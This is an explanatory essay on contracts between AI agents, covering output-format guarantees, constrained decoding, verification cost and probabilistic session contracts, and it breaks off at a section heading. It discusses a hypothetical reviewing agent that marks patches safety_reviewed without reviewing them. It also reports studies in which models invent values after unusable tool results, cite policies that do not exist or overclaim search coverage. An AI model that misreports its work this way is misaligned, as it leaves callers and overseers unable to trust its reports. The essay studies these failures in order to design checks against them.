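# Contracts between cooperating AI agents: output guarantees, the cost of checking, and trust

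## What is a contract between two AI agents?

A contract between two AI agents explicitly states what one agent (the caller) must supply when it requests work, and what the other agent (the provider) then guarantees about the result. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers have attached such statements to the parts of a program since the 1980s. It resembles the service agreements that businesses sign with the operators of networks and data centres. The caller can check the result, which takes money, computation and time (the verification cost), or rely on the provider's guarantee.

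### How agents call tools and other agents

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. A model without tools can only suggest steps, and the user has to carry them out, for example by opening the document, running the pipeline or sending the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent has tools for these steps. A tool is software, such as a weather service or a database query, with a name and a description that the model receives as text. When the model produces a request for a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces another request or a final answer. A request may also go to a second agent with its own model and tools.

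Most of what follows involves two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how an agent finds and uses a tool. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates a task to another. Both leave the parties to decide what counts as a good result and how to check that a promised step took place.

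Under MCP, the agent's side first requests a server's list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the fields a request must contain and their types. The agent's side then sends a tool's name and arguments, for instance `get_weather` with the location "New York", and the server returns the data or an error. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) explains that the A2A protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The caller gets a card describing the provider, a task with an identifier and a state such as "working", "failed" or "completed", and whatever the task produced, but not the provider's model, memory, tools or plan. The provider's own code sets the state to "completed", so it means only that the provider has reported the task as done.

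The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both projects, writes that the client needs only "a stable contract for assigning work and following the result". That contract covers the exchange of messages. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) found that neither MCP's November 2025 version nor A2A 1.0.1 defines a tamper-evident log, a record in which any later change can be detected. For contracts about the work itself, one has to go back to older literature.

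### Design by contract

Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, developed the best-known theory of contracts between pieces of software. His *Design by Contract* (1991) starts with a choice every programmer makes many times a day, whether to write the instructions for a subtask on the spot or hand it to a separate routine, a named piece of program that other pieces can call. Handing over the subtask is like hiring a contractor, which requires written terms.

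Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, gives the example of a Paris courier. The customer must supply a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation is the other side's benefit. The list also limits what each side must do. The courier does not have to deliver a package that is too heavy or unpaid, and the customer does not have to do anything beyond meeting the listed conditions. Meyer calls this the "No Hidden Clauses" rule.

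In a program, the customer's obligation becomes a precondition, which the caller must ensure is true before the work starts, and the courier's becomes a postcondition, which the provider must ensure is true of the result. Meyer's running example is a routine called `put` that stores an element under a key in a table of limited size. Its precondition is that the table is not full. Its postcondition is that looking up the key now returns the element and that the table holds exactly one more element than before. A third kind of condition, the invariant, applies to the table rather than to any single routine. In this example, the invariant is that the number of elements is always between zero and the capacity. Whatever creates a table must establish the invariant, and every routine open to callers must leave it true on exit, though a routine may break it temporarily while running.

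Computer scientists write such a claim as a Hoare triple, after Tony Hoare, who introduced the notation's ancestor in 1969:

{P} C {Q}

In the triple {P} C {Q}, P is the precondition, C is the program and Q is the postcondition. The triple means that if C starts in a state where P is true, and C finishes, then Q is true in the resulting state. Showing that C finishes needs a separate argument. Adding an invariant I gives the full requirement on a routine, {P and I} C {Q and I}. The triple does not cover runs that start with P false, so `put` may do anything to a full table without breaking its contract. A provider therefore prefers a strict P, which rules out awkward cases, and a weak Q, while a caller prefers the opposite. Meyer describes the extreme case of a provider whose precondition is "false", which can never be in breach because no call is ever correct.

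The split also determines who is at fault. The caller is at fault if the precondition is false when the call arrives, and the provider is at fault if the precondition was true but the postcondition is false on return. Assigning fault this way requires something to check both conditions at those moments. The Eiffel system can do this as the program runs and report violations. Meyer compares this mechanism to a Chamber of Commerce that is independent of both parties.

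Apart from the occasional false alarm, a provider that cannot meet its contract has two proper responses. It can try again by another route, or it can put its data back in order and report failure to the caller. Meyer was appalled to find a third response in an Ada programming textbook. Given a negative number, the book's square-root routine prints a message and then returns normally, so the caller carries on as if it had a valid answer.

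The theory also covers work that a provider passes to a subcontractor. The subcontractor may accept more cases than the original contract requires, or deliver more than it promises, but may not demand more or deliver less. *Building bug-free O-O software*, an introduction from Meyer's company, Eiffel Software, calls a breach of this rule "dishonest subcontracting". The caller can't easily notice a breach because it knows only its contract with the first provider.

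### Why Meyer has only one side check

Meyer's rule is that a condition should be handled either in the precondition, which the caller must guarantee, or in the provider's own instructions, "but never in both". Programming textbooks of the time instead recommended defensive programming, in which every module tests everything it depends on, even if the caller has already tested it. They reasoned that an extra check can do no harm. Meyer thought extra checks did a good deal of harm, because they add code that can itself go wrong, which invites further checks.

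A caller can sometimes guarantee a condition without testing it. If it has just added an item to a queue, it knows that the queue is not empty and can remove an item without checking. In other cases, the test would take as much computation as the task. For example, a system of linear equations has a unique solution only if its matrix has a property called regularity, and testing for regularity takes essentially the same computation as solving the equations. In this case, Meyer advises skipping the advance test, attempting the solution and having the provider report whether it succeeded.

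Meyer also allows developers to stop checking a library's postconditions, its guarantees about results, once they release it believing that no bugs remain. Eiffel still checks the preconditions by default, because the newer programs that call the library probably contain mistakes.

All of this assumes a provider whose behaviour is fixed by its code. In Meyer's theory a violated condition is always a bug. Once someone corrects the faulty line, the fault disappears from every later call, so confidence earned before release carries over to calls made afterwards. An agent built on a language model gives much less basis for such confidence. The model usually draws each output at random from a range of likely ones, so the same request can produce a good result one day and a bad one the next, with no faulty line to correct. A contract for such an agent has to allow for this variation. The operator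 may also replace the model without changing its name.

Two of Meyer's other assumptions may not hold for agents. His No Hidden Clauses rule is for contracts "between honest parties". He also assumes that a condition the caller has tested stays true until the provider acts on it. Meyer saw that this would fail once several processors share the same data. For example, a caller may find room in a queue, but another caller may fill it before the first one's item arrives. Agents that work in parallel on shared files are in this position much of the time.

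Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) departs from Meyer by requiring servers to validate all inputs, whatever the caller has guaranteed. If a tool has an output schema, servers must conform to it and clients should validate the result against it, so both sides look at the same condition. Meyer's argument does not clearly count against this. He reserved contracts for bugs inside a system and left bad input from outside, such as a user's typing error, to ordinary tests. A message from another company's agent is more like that typing error than like a call between two routines that one team maintains. Which conditions are worth checking twice remains an open question, and the answer depends heavily on what the provider has promised.

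### Promises about a rate

Businesses that buy a service whose quality varies usually accept a promise about its average quality. Cloud and network operators, for example, offer service-level agreements, which have three parts. The indicator is the quantity to measure, such as the share of requests that receive a valid reply. The target, or service level, is the rate the provider promises to reach over a stated period, say 99% in each calendar month. The remedy is what the provider owes if it misses the target, commonly a credit against the next bill.

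A postcondition covers every correct call, so a single bad result breaks it. A service level of 99% over 10,000 requests allows 100 bad replies, and a caller that receives one of them has no claim under the agreement. One bad reply is also weak evidence that the provider missed the agreed rate. If failures are independent, a provider that delivers exactly 99% will still return at least one bad reply in about 63% of batches of 100 requests. The parties therefore need a count over many requests, made by someone they both accept, and an indicator that can be measured. The share of replies in the right format is easy to measure, but the share of reviews done properly is hard to measure. The remedy for a missed service level refunds part of the fee but does not cover the damage caused by a bad reply.

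### Format guarantees and process guarantees

Contracts among software agents are much older than language models. In the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, a program that needs a task done announces it to other programs, those able to do it submit bids, and the announcer awards the contract to one of them. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) observes that this settles who should do a task, and proposes contracts that also limit the resources the agent may use and specify what it must deliver. In one example, an agent that reviews code must return a summary, a list of issues and a true-or-false approval, and must correctly identify at least 80% of the issues.

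The requirement about the three fields is a format guarantee, which is a promise about the form of an output. A short program can check it from the output alone. The 80% requirement is harder to confirm, because a caller would have to know the issues already to count the missing ones. Elsewhere, Ye and Tan give "response_generated AND reviewed" as an example of a success condition. A caller can see that a response exists, but can't confirm from the output alone that someone reviewed it. A promise that a step was carried out, such as this review, is a process guarantee.

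For example, three agents might maintain a piece of software. A coding agent writes a patch (a small change to the source code) and sends it to a reviewing agent. The reviewing agent is supposed to check each patch for safety flaws, hold back any that have one, and pass the rest to a release agent, which installs them in the live product. Each patch reaches the release agent with the field `safety_reviewed: true`. The release agent is the caller because it asked for reviewed patches, and the reviewing agent is the provider.

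The release agent can confirm in a few milliseconds that the field is present and that its value is "true" or "false", but it cannot confirm that the review took place. A review does not change a patch that passes, so the patch is the same either way. In the triple {P} C {Q}, Q describes the state after C, and here the only trace C leaves is a field that the provider can fill in without running C. The release agent could commission its own review, much as a caller could test a matrix by solving the equations. That would give it some information about the patch, but would not establish whether the first review took place, because any flaw it found might be one that a genuine earlier review had missed.

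As an invented example, suppose that 10% of patches have a flaw, and that a review finds 80% of flaws and raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 patches, 100 are flawed. If the reviewing agent does its work, it stops 80 of those and passes on 920 patches, of which 20, or about 2.2%, are flawed. If it skips the work and fills in the review field anyway, it passes on all 1,000 patches, of which 10% are flawed. Its message passes the same format check in both cases.

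Under Meyer's rule, the provider is to blame for a false `safety_reviewed: true`, but somebody has to detect the violation first. A flaw that surfaces in the live product does not prove a violation, because even a genuine review misses one flaw in five. Meanwhile, the reviewing agent's operator has saved $2,000 on the 1,000 patches, and the product's owner has taken on 80 additional flaws that cost $100 each.

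## What does a guaranteed output format promise?

Developers usually write a format guarantee as a JSON schema. JSON is a text format that stores data as named fields with values. Besides the required fields and their types, a JSON schema can fix how many items a list may hold and what pattern an identifier must follow. A minimal schema for the agent that reviews patches has one field:

```
{
  "type": "object",
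  "properties": {"safety_reviewed": {"type": "boolean"}},
  "required": ["safety_reviewed"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The type "boolean" permits only true or false. Apart from spacing, just two replies fit the schema: `{"safety_reviewed": true}` and `{"safety_reviewed": false}`.

There are two common ways to get such a reply from a language model. The caller can put the schema in the prompt, test the reply with a program called a validator, and ask again if the reply fails. Or the program that runs the model can use constrained decoding, which blocks any continuation that would break the schema.

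### How constrained decoding works

A language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the surrounding program uses them to draw the next token at random. Constrained decoding changes the scores before the draw.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the procedure as a loop. The program turns the schema into a grammar, from which it can work out which tokens may follow any unfinished reply. At each step it updates its position in the grammar, computes a mask that marks every token as allowed or not, applies the mask to the model's scores and draws a token. The loop stops when it draws the token that ends the reply. To apply the mask, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the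 program sets the score of each disallowed token to minus infinity, which softmax converts into a probability of zero. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, the new probability of an allowed token is

p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(a) over all a in A)

With the one-field schema, the mask forces the reply to begin with `{"safety_reviewed":`, so the value is the first part that can vary. Suppose that at this point the unconstrained model would give 30% to "true", 10% to "false", 20% to "null" (JSON's word for an empty value) and 40% to other tokens, such as the first word of "I could not open the patch". The mask removes "null" and the other tokens. The remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 100%, so the program draws "true" with a probability of 75% and "false" with 25%. After that, only the closing brace and the end token can follow.

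The probability of "true" has risen from 30% to 75%, although neither the patch nor the review has changed. A model that has to fill this field will write true or false even if its input contains no evidence of a review.

Enforcing a format this way can add little delay. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured two widely used engines (the programs that compute the masks). XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to compile a schema and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average to compile a schema, and 19.5 seconds for the most complex one.

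### Where the guarantee stops

A guaranteed output format makes a conditional promise, like a Hoare triple. The reply will fit the schema if the engine fully supports the schema and generation finishes, but either condition can fail.

Providers cap the length of a reply, and a reply that reaches the cap breaks off in the middle. The fragment is not valid JSON, even though the mask allowed every token in it. A provider's safety filter may also return a refusal instead of an answer. In the experiments for *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), which did not use schemas, Anthropic's filter refused 340 of 4,527 requests to Claude 4.7 Opus. The study could leave those requests out of its scores, but a caller waiting for a result has to handle them.

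Incomplete support for schemas is a larger problem. Geng and colleagues collected almost 10,000 schemas from real software and tested six engines on them. OpenAI's engine accepted only 9% of a set of hard schemas, but every reply it produced for those was valid. XGrammar, run with a much smaller model, accepted 69% of the same set and produced valid replies for only 41% of those it accepted. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar allowed at least one invalid text in 38 of 45 categories of rules. These figures date from January 2025, and engines change quickly, but they show that an engine can accept a schema without enforcing all of it. A caller that depends on a particular rule still has a reason to run its own validator.

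Long and complex replies expose several of these limits together. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of late 2025 on extracting data from 35 PDF documents. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts gave valid output. The failures included 41 empty replies, 9 truncated ones and 31 with a stray comma, an error that constrained decoding rules out. With the providers' own constrained modes, however, the number of valid replies fell to 77. Most of the drop came from a résumé schema that had given 26 valid replies before but that every provider rejected in constrained mode. On a financial schema with 369 fields, no model produced a valid reply in either mode.

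### Valid replies and correct replies

Without constrained decoding, compliance varies widely between models. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, put schemas in the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 and validated 3,997 replies. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The most common fault was wrapping the JSON in code-block markers. Removing the markers repaired only 48% of these replies, and most of the rest also exceeded a length limit. With up to three retries at each step, 948 of 973 runs finished. Verma likens the schema to one of Meyer's postconditions, except that the only remedy for a violation is to run the model again.

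Constrained decoding can make every reply valid on simpler tasks. Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, between 79% and 100% of replies were valid, depending on the model. With either of the two engines tested, all of them were. Some content errors remained. One task required two tool calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, which the schema permitted. Another model produced both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

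Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured how often valid output is also correct when it triggers an action. Four open models turned 300 restaurant orders into JSON objects. In constrained mode, all of their output was valid. The strongest model got 81.3% of the orders exactly right and the weakest 2%. Qwen3-30B got 30.7% right, and in 14.3% of cases it accepted an order that it should have stopped. For instance, a customer asked for no dairy but also for cheese sauce on the fries, and the model placed the order.

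Larger models show a similar gap when they extract facts from text. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models. The top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, returned valid JSON in 99.3% of cases, but 79.8% of its values were correct. The scoring is strict and counts "United States" as wrong where the reference answer is "American". The strongest models now available probably make fewer content errors than these did, but a caller that checks only validity would not see the improvement.

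### The same model from different vendors

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can run the model and sell access. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is a public test of how well these vendors run Moonshot's Kimi models. It sends each vendor 4,000 requests and counts how many of the resulting tool calls fit the schema. In November 2025, Moonshot's own service and five outside vendors scored 100% on one version of Kimi K2. Six other vendors and serving programs scored between 72% and 76%.

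The test also measures whether a vendor's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. Groq's tool calls all fitted the schema, but it scored 69.5% on this measure, below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable. So a vendor can return correctly formatted calls at the wrong times. The score measures similarity to Moonshot's service rather than correctness, and Moonshot competes with the vendors it tests.

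A low score for tool calling may have little to do with the model itself. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer reports that a first run of Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, produced 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's service. vLLM had dropped a setting that tells the model to begin its turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. After fixes for this and two other faults, 1,007 of 1,325 calls were valid. The remaining errors included calls to tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service prevents by constrained decoding. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) covers a wider set of vendors and concludes that the model's name is not enough to identify what a caller is buying. A format guarantee therefore has to come from the vendor that serves the model.

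### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

If the mask blocks the model's most likely token, the rest of the reply may be worse. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. Geng and colleagues repeated three of those tasks with a small Llama model and found slight gains in nearly every case. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. Geng's format put a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field, so the model could work through the problem first. A schema with only an answer field might do more harm.

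Later results are mixed. Li found no significant difference in correct orders for three of the four models, while the weakest improved from 0% to 2%. In the tests by Ferguson and colleagues, GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0% in constrained mode, while GPT-5.2's rose slightly on the same documents and from 6.2% to 51.0% on research papers. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) attributes the effect to the combination of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validator. This fits the results better than any general claim that formats help or hurt, and it means a caller would have to test its own combination.

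### When a tool returns "ok" without a usable value

Many tool replies carry a status field next to the data. Both fields can fit the schema even when the data are useless, as when the status is "ok" and the value is "[REDACTED]". *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do after receiving such a reply.

They wrote 1,024 requests for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call the tool, which returned the same unusable result however often the model tried again. A second model classified the answers, labelling an answer dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, whether invented or copied from the corrupted data, or if it blamed a policy or restriction that did not exist. The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 requests for data that the tool was described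 as able to provide. Of the two prompts used, one only described the task, while the other, typical of deployed systems, also included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers, task-only prompt | Dishonest answers, deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value, such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
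| Outdated or expired data | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Under the deployment prompt, 14.1% of all answers were dishonest, and all of them followed a reply with the status "ok". The zero rates are based on 172 answers, so the true rate could be about 1%, but the difference from 45.3% is far too large to be chance. The highest rates came when there was something where the value should have been. In these cases the tool returns normally after an error, like the square-root routine that appalled Meyer.

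Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt to verify that the result contained the requested information, which cut the dishonest share from 14.1% to 6.5%. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with a similar one cut it to 4.5%. The most effective addition cut it to 0.87%. It required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer, and listed the cases that count as failure. The researchers attribute the difference to the named failure state, which gives the model something to write other than an answer.

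The same addition helped less with the prompts that ship with popular agent frameworks, reducing the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% for CrewAI and from 12.1% to 5.8% for smolagents. None of the nine frameworks examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. Programs that later process the answer can also use the status line. When a model declared a failure, its answer was honest more than 99% of the time, whereas nearly half of the answers that omitted the line contained fabrications.

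Three other models showed the same pattern, although all four are older than today's leading models. The tools were simulated, the judging model came from the same family as the main model, and humans checked only 30 answers. Because every tool result was unusable, the study can't show how often the status line would lead a model to reject good data.

### Tool outputs that hide their limits

A tool can also work correctly but return text that doesn't show how much of the job it did. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. The archive held 4,772 documents from 1920, but a search for them began with "Found 20 document(s)" because the tool fetched at most 20.

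Jeffries showed three models the same tool results in two wordings, one that omitted the limits and one that stated them. The table gives the share of answers that made a claim the evidence could not support. Each figure is based on 120 answers.

| What the output omitted | Example | Limits omitted | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the tool searched | "Searched the FULL text", after at most 1,000,000 characters | 100% | 8% |
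| The total number of matches | "Found 20 document(s)", out of 4,772 | 62% | 0% |
| That a value is an estimate | A page number calculated from a position in the text | 100% | 20% |
| What kind of thing a number identifies | A document number that also works as the number of an unrelated scan | 100% | 94% |

Adding a second model as a verifier did not help while the limits stayed hidden. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers, ten for each of the first three omissions, and asked three models whether the tool's output supported them. The models accepted the answers all 90 times when the output omitted the limits and rejected them all 90 times when it included them. Accepting them was reasonable in the first case, since an answer of "exactly 20 documents" does match an output that shows only 20. A further test used 46 false answers that agents had written. Acceptance stayed at 98% when verifiers were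 asked whether an answer was correct rather than supported. It fell to 61% when they were given the missing facts but asked only about support, and to zero when both changes were made.

Labels did little to prevent identifiers from being confused. Nearly every document number in the archive was also a valid scan number, so when a request used one in place of the other, the system returned "200 OK" and the wrong scan. Jeffries concludes that preventing this error requires enforcement in code, for example a separate type for each kind of number, so that the system rejects a document number where a scan number is required.

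These rates do not measure how common such omissions are, because Jeffries chose cases where the system was known to fail and did not let the agents search again. The clearer wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the disclosures may explain only part of the effect. The same audit also found the problem in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, where one output reported messages outside the search window as "not found". The project has since accepted a correction.

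### What a format contract must say about errors and missing data

The yes/no field has no place for a review that never ran. In the earlier example, permitting null as a third value would give it a third of the probability and reduce "true" from 75% to 50%. Null is still ambiguous, because it could mean that no review took place, that the review crashed or that the reviewer reached no verdict. It may not even be available. A developer of the coding tool Kilocode complained in *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API* that Moonshot's service rejected "null" as a type, although JSON Schema permits it. Named states avoid both problems:

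```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "review_status": {"enum": ["passed", "flaw_found", "not_run", "error"]},
    "files_reviewed": {"type": "integer"},
    "files_in_patch": {"type": "integer"}
  },
  "required": ["review_status", "files_reviewed", "files_in_patch"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The contract should also define when each state applies, as the successful prompt did in the study by Sethi and colleagues. A provider can still write "passed" without doing a review, but it no longer has to choose between two wrong answers when a review crashes. The two counts show how much of the patch the review covered, and the program that opens the files should fill them in, since a model might guess. For a search tool, the equivalent fields would be the total number of matches, the number returned and the portion of the text searched. Estimates need a field that marks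 them as estimates.

The contract should also define what empty values mean. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish a field that is explicitly null from one that is absent, because a model that leaves out existing information makes a different error from one that invents it. In a review, an empty list of issues should mean the reviewer looked and found none, and the contract should forbid an empty list when the status is "not_run". JSON Schema can express this rule, but not every engine will enforce it during generation, so the caller's validator should check it.

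Error messages deserve the same care, because an agent may use them to try again. In 32% of the retry messages in Verma's tests, the only error listed was unreadable JSON, even though the text inside the code fences also broke a schema rule. Verma suggests checking the inner text first and naming the broken rule, but whether this would improve retries is untested.

Some failures, such as truncated replies, refusals and schemas that the provider rejects, produce no valid reply, so no field can report them. The contract has to state how the provider will signal each one and what the caller does next. Li recommends failing closed, which means treating a check that crashed or gave no usable answer as a denial. The release agent would then install a patch only after a complete, valid reply with the status "passed" and equal file counts.

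## How can a contract cover an agent that does not behave the same way twice?

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} covers every run that starts correctly. An agent built on a language model, whose output varies between runs, can seldom promise that much about anything harder than format. A contract for such an agent has to attach a probability p to the postcondition:

Pr(Q is true after C, given that P was true before) ≥ p

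A contract can require that at least a share p of the runs that start correctly also end correctly. The developer still has to decide what happens in the other runs and how to apply p to a session of a hundred steps, and the caller still has to find out whether the agent reaches p.

### Retrying until the conditions hold

*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer of ordinary code around each call to a model. The developer defines input and output types, much like schemas, and describes each field in words that the model also receives. The layer also has conditions on meaning, each written as a small function that returns true or raises an error with an explanation, such as "the summary names a file that is not in the patch".

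On each call, the layer checks the type of the input, tests the preconditions, runs an optional intermediate step, has the model generate an output of the required type, and tests the postconditions. If a condition fails and the developer has switched on repair, the layer sends the error message back to the model and asks for a corrected version. The prompt keeps the errors from earlier attempts so that the model is less likely to repeat them. The developer sets the maximum number of attempts.

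The layer can also repair inputs, whereas Meyer holds the caller responsible for a bad request. The model may fill a missing field with a default or a value extracted from the text. This is convenient for an email address but risky for a patch identifier, because the reviewing agent could review the wrong patch and truthfully report that it passed.

Retries also raise the share of calls that pass the postconditions by more than they raise the share that end with a good output. Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are good, and the postconditions accept every good output and one bad output in five. A first attempt then passes 84% of the time. With up to three independent attempts, 99.6% of calls end in a pass, but only 94.8% end with a good output. The layer estimates an agent's success probability from the passes among its recent calls, so its estimate would be about 99.6%.

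When every attempt fails, the layer still runs the developer's method, which can return a safe default of the right type. Leoveanu-Condrei calls this "degrading from verified to best-effort behavior". The caller may receive a well-formed result even when the contract failed, so it needs to know whether the contract held. For the reviewing agent, the only safe default would be a status such as "not_run".

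Leoveanu-Condrei also proposes that two agents that satisfy the same contracts are functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts. They may still differ in success probability, in cost, and in how complex a set of conditions they could satisfy. A caller could therefore choose the cheapest agent that meets its terms. However, the equivalence covers only what the conditions check. Under a contract that covers only format, an agent that always writes "passed" is equivalent to a careful reviewer and costs less. The proposal includes no experiments, so how often repair succeeds in practice is unknown.

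### Rules for a whole session

An agent that works through many steps can break a rule halfway and still end with an acceptable result. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, therefore writes contracts for the whole session. A contract is a tuple (P, I, G, R):

- P is the set of preconditions for the session.
- I is the set of invariants, which are conditions on the agent's state at every step, such as "the output contains no personal data".
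- G is the set of governance rules, which restrict the agent's actions, for example by a spending limit or a ban on certain tools.
- R is the recovery mechanism, which selects a corrective action for a broken rule, such as asking the model again and naming the rule.

Each invariant and governance rule is either hard or soft. A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract. An agent may break a soft rule, such as one requiring a professional tone, if it recovers soon enough.

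Let H(t) be the share of hard rules that the agent keeps at step t, and S(t) the share of soft rules. Over a session of T steps, an agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if two statements are true whenever the preconditions hold at the start:

Pr(H(t) = 1 at every step t) ≥ p

Pr(after every step t with S(t) < 1 − δ, S returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p

With p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, at least 99% of sessions must have no hard violations. In at least 99% of sessions, the agent must also recover within three steps each time it breaks more than a tenth of the soft rules. The definition sets no time limit for breaking a tenth or fewer, so an agent with ten soft rules could break the same one at every step and still satisfy the contract.

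Long sessions make the hard requirement severe. If an agent keeps every rule at a given step with probability q, and steps are independent, it gets through T steps without a violation with probability q^T. For q = 0.99 and T = 100 that is 37%. Recovery changes the sum for soft rules. If it repairs a violation with probability r, the chance that no violation goes unrepaired is at least

1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

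which for r = 0.95 comes to 95%. Recovery can't undo a hard violation, such as a leaked password. To get through 100 steps with a probability of 99%, an agent has to keep its hard rules at each step with a probability of about 99.99%.

Bhardwaj also derives a bound on drift, a score D between 0 and 1 for how far behaviour has moved from what the contract describes. The model for it is an equation from the theory of random processes:

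dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

α is the steady rate at which behaviour drifts, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ scales the random noise dW. The correction grows with the current drift D, so on average it balances the steady rate when α = γD, giving a long-run mean of α/γ. If drift adds 0.02 per step and enforcement removes a fifth of the current drift per step, the mean settles at 0.1. A stronger correction lowers both the mean and the variance, which is σ²/2γ.

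The result follows from the equation, so it holds for agents only as far as the equation describes them. The result also assumes that α, γ and σ stay constant, that correction is proportional to drift, and that the session lasts long enough for the process to settle. Bhardwaj concedes that six-turn sessions may be too short for that. The condition highlighted in the theorem, γ > α, ensures only that the mean stays below 1, and the score cannot exceed 1 anyway.

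### A test over 1,980 sessions

Bhardwaj tested the framework in four experiments with up to seven models, all on ten financial-advice tasks. The central experiment had 420 sessions of six turns each. In half of them, the model received the contract's rules in its prompt, a monitor checked 12 rules at every turn, and the program asked the model again after a soft violation. In the other half, the model received the task without the rules, and the program did not monitor it or ask again. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the replies.

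In the main result, agents with contracts detect 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts miss. Part of this difference follows from the experiment's design, because the agents without contracts had no monitor and so could not detect any violations. Bhardwaj compares the contract to a test suite, which reveals bugs without causing them.

That comparison does not support the claim that the contract exposed violations that were there all along. For that, the sessions without contracts would need to contain a similar number of violations, but when the study replayed them through the same evaluator, it found only 0 to 0.3 per session. If the replay measured the same thing, the agents with contracts broke soft rules about 60 times as often as the others. Otherwise, the two sets of figures are not comparable.

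The figures for hard rules are better evidence that the contract changed behaviour. The share of hard rules kept rose from 83.8% to 88.2% for Mistral Large 3 and from 91.4% to 94.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the other five models showed no significant difference. But the agents with contracts also had the rules in their prompt, which alone may explain the gain. The p in the definition measures how often a session has no hard violations at all, so it can't be read from these shares. Mistral's sessions under contract averaged 4.23 hard violations.

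The evidence for the drift bound is weak too. Under the equation, drift that starts below its long-run mean rises fastest at the beginning and then levels off. In a second experiment with 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift instead stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the last. In another experiment, Bhardwaj removed parts of the contract one at a time. Removing recovery should have raised the drift, since recovery is the source of γ, but for all four models the average drift stayed the same to three decimals and the number of soft violations did not change. The study describes these sessions as independent runs, and if they were, such exact agreement would be very unlikely.

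The monitor found every violation in a separate benchmark of 200 scenarios, but this result provides little evidence about agents. Bhardwaj wrote both the scenarios and the monitor, and the scenarios are prepared records in which a field such as `pii_detected: true` already gives the answer. Bhardwaj acknowledges that high accuracy here is "by design". The definition of (p, δ, k)-satisfaction is useful without these results, because developers who use it must state which violations are tolerable and for how long.

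### Limits on resources

Ye and Tan avoid much of the uncertainty by limiting what an agent consumes. Their contracts cap tokens, tool calls, rounds of work, time and money. A program outside the agent tracks usage and blocks the next step once the agent reaches a cap, whatever the model produces. When an agent delegates, the budgets it hands out must not total more than its own.

In a test on 70 programming problems, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. With a contract, the pair could use up to 50,000 tokens and three rounds. Without one, it could use up to six rounds and had no token limit. The contract cut average token use by 90%, largely by preventing a few cases of extremely high use. The pair solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it. That difference is not statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily fail to detect a real drop in the number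 of problems solved.

Even these limits can be exceeded, because the program gets a call's token count only after the call returns. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program stopped it. A cap on resources also does not ensure that the agent does the work, since a reviewing agent that skips its reviews will still stay within budget.

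### Rules about the order of actions

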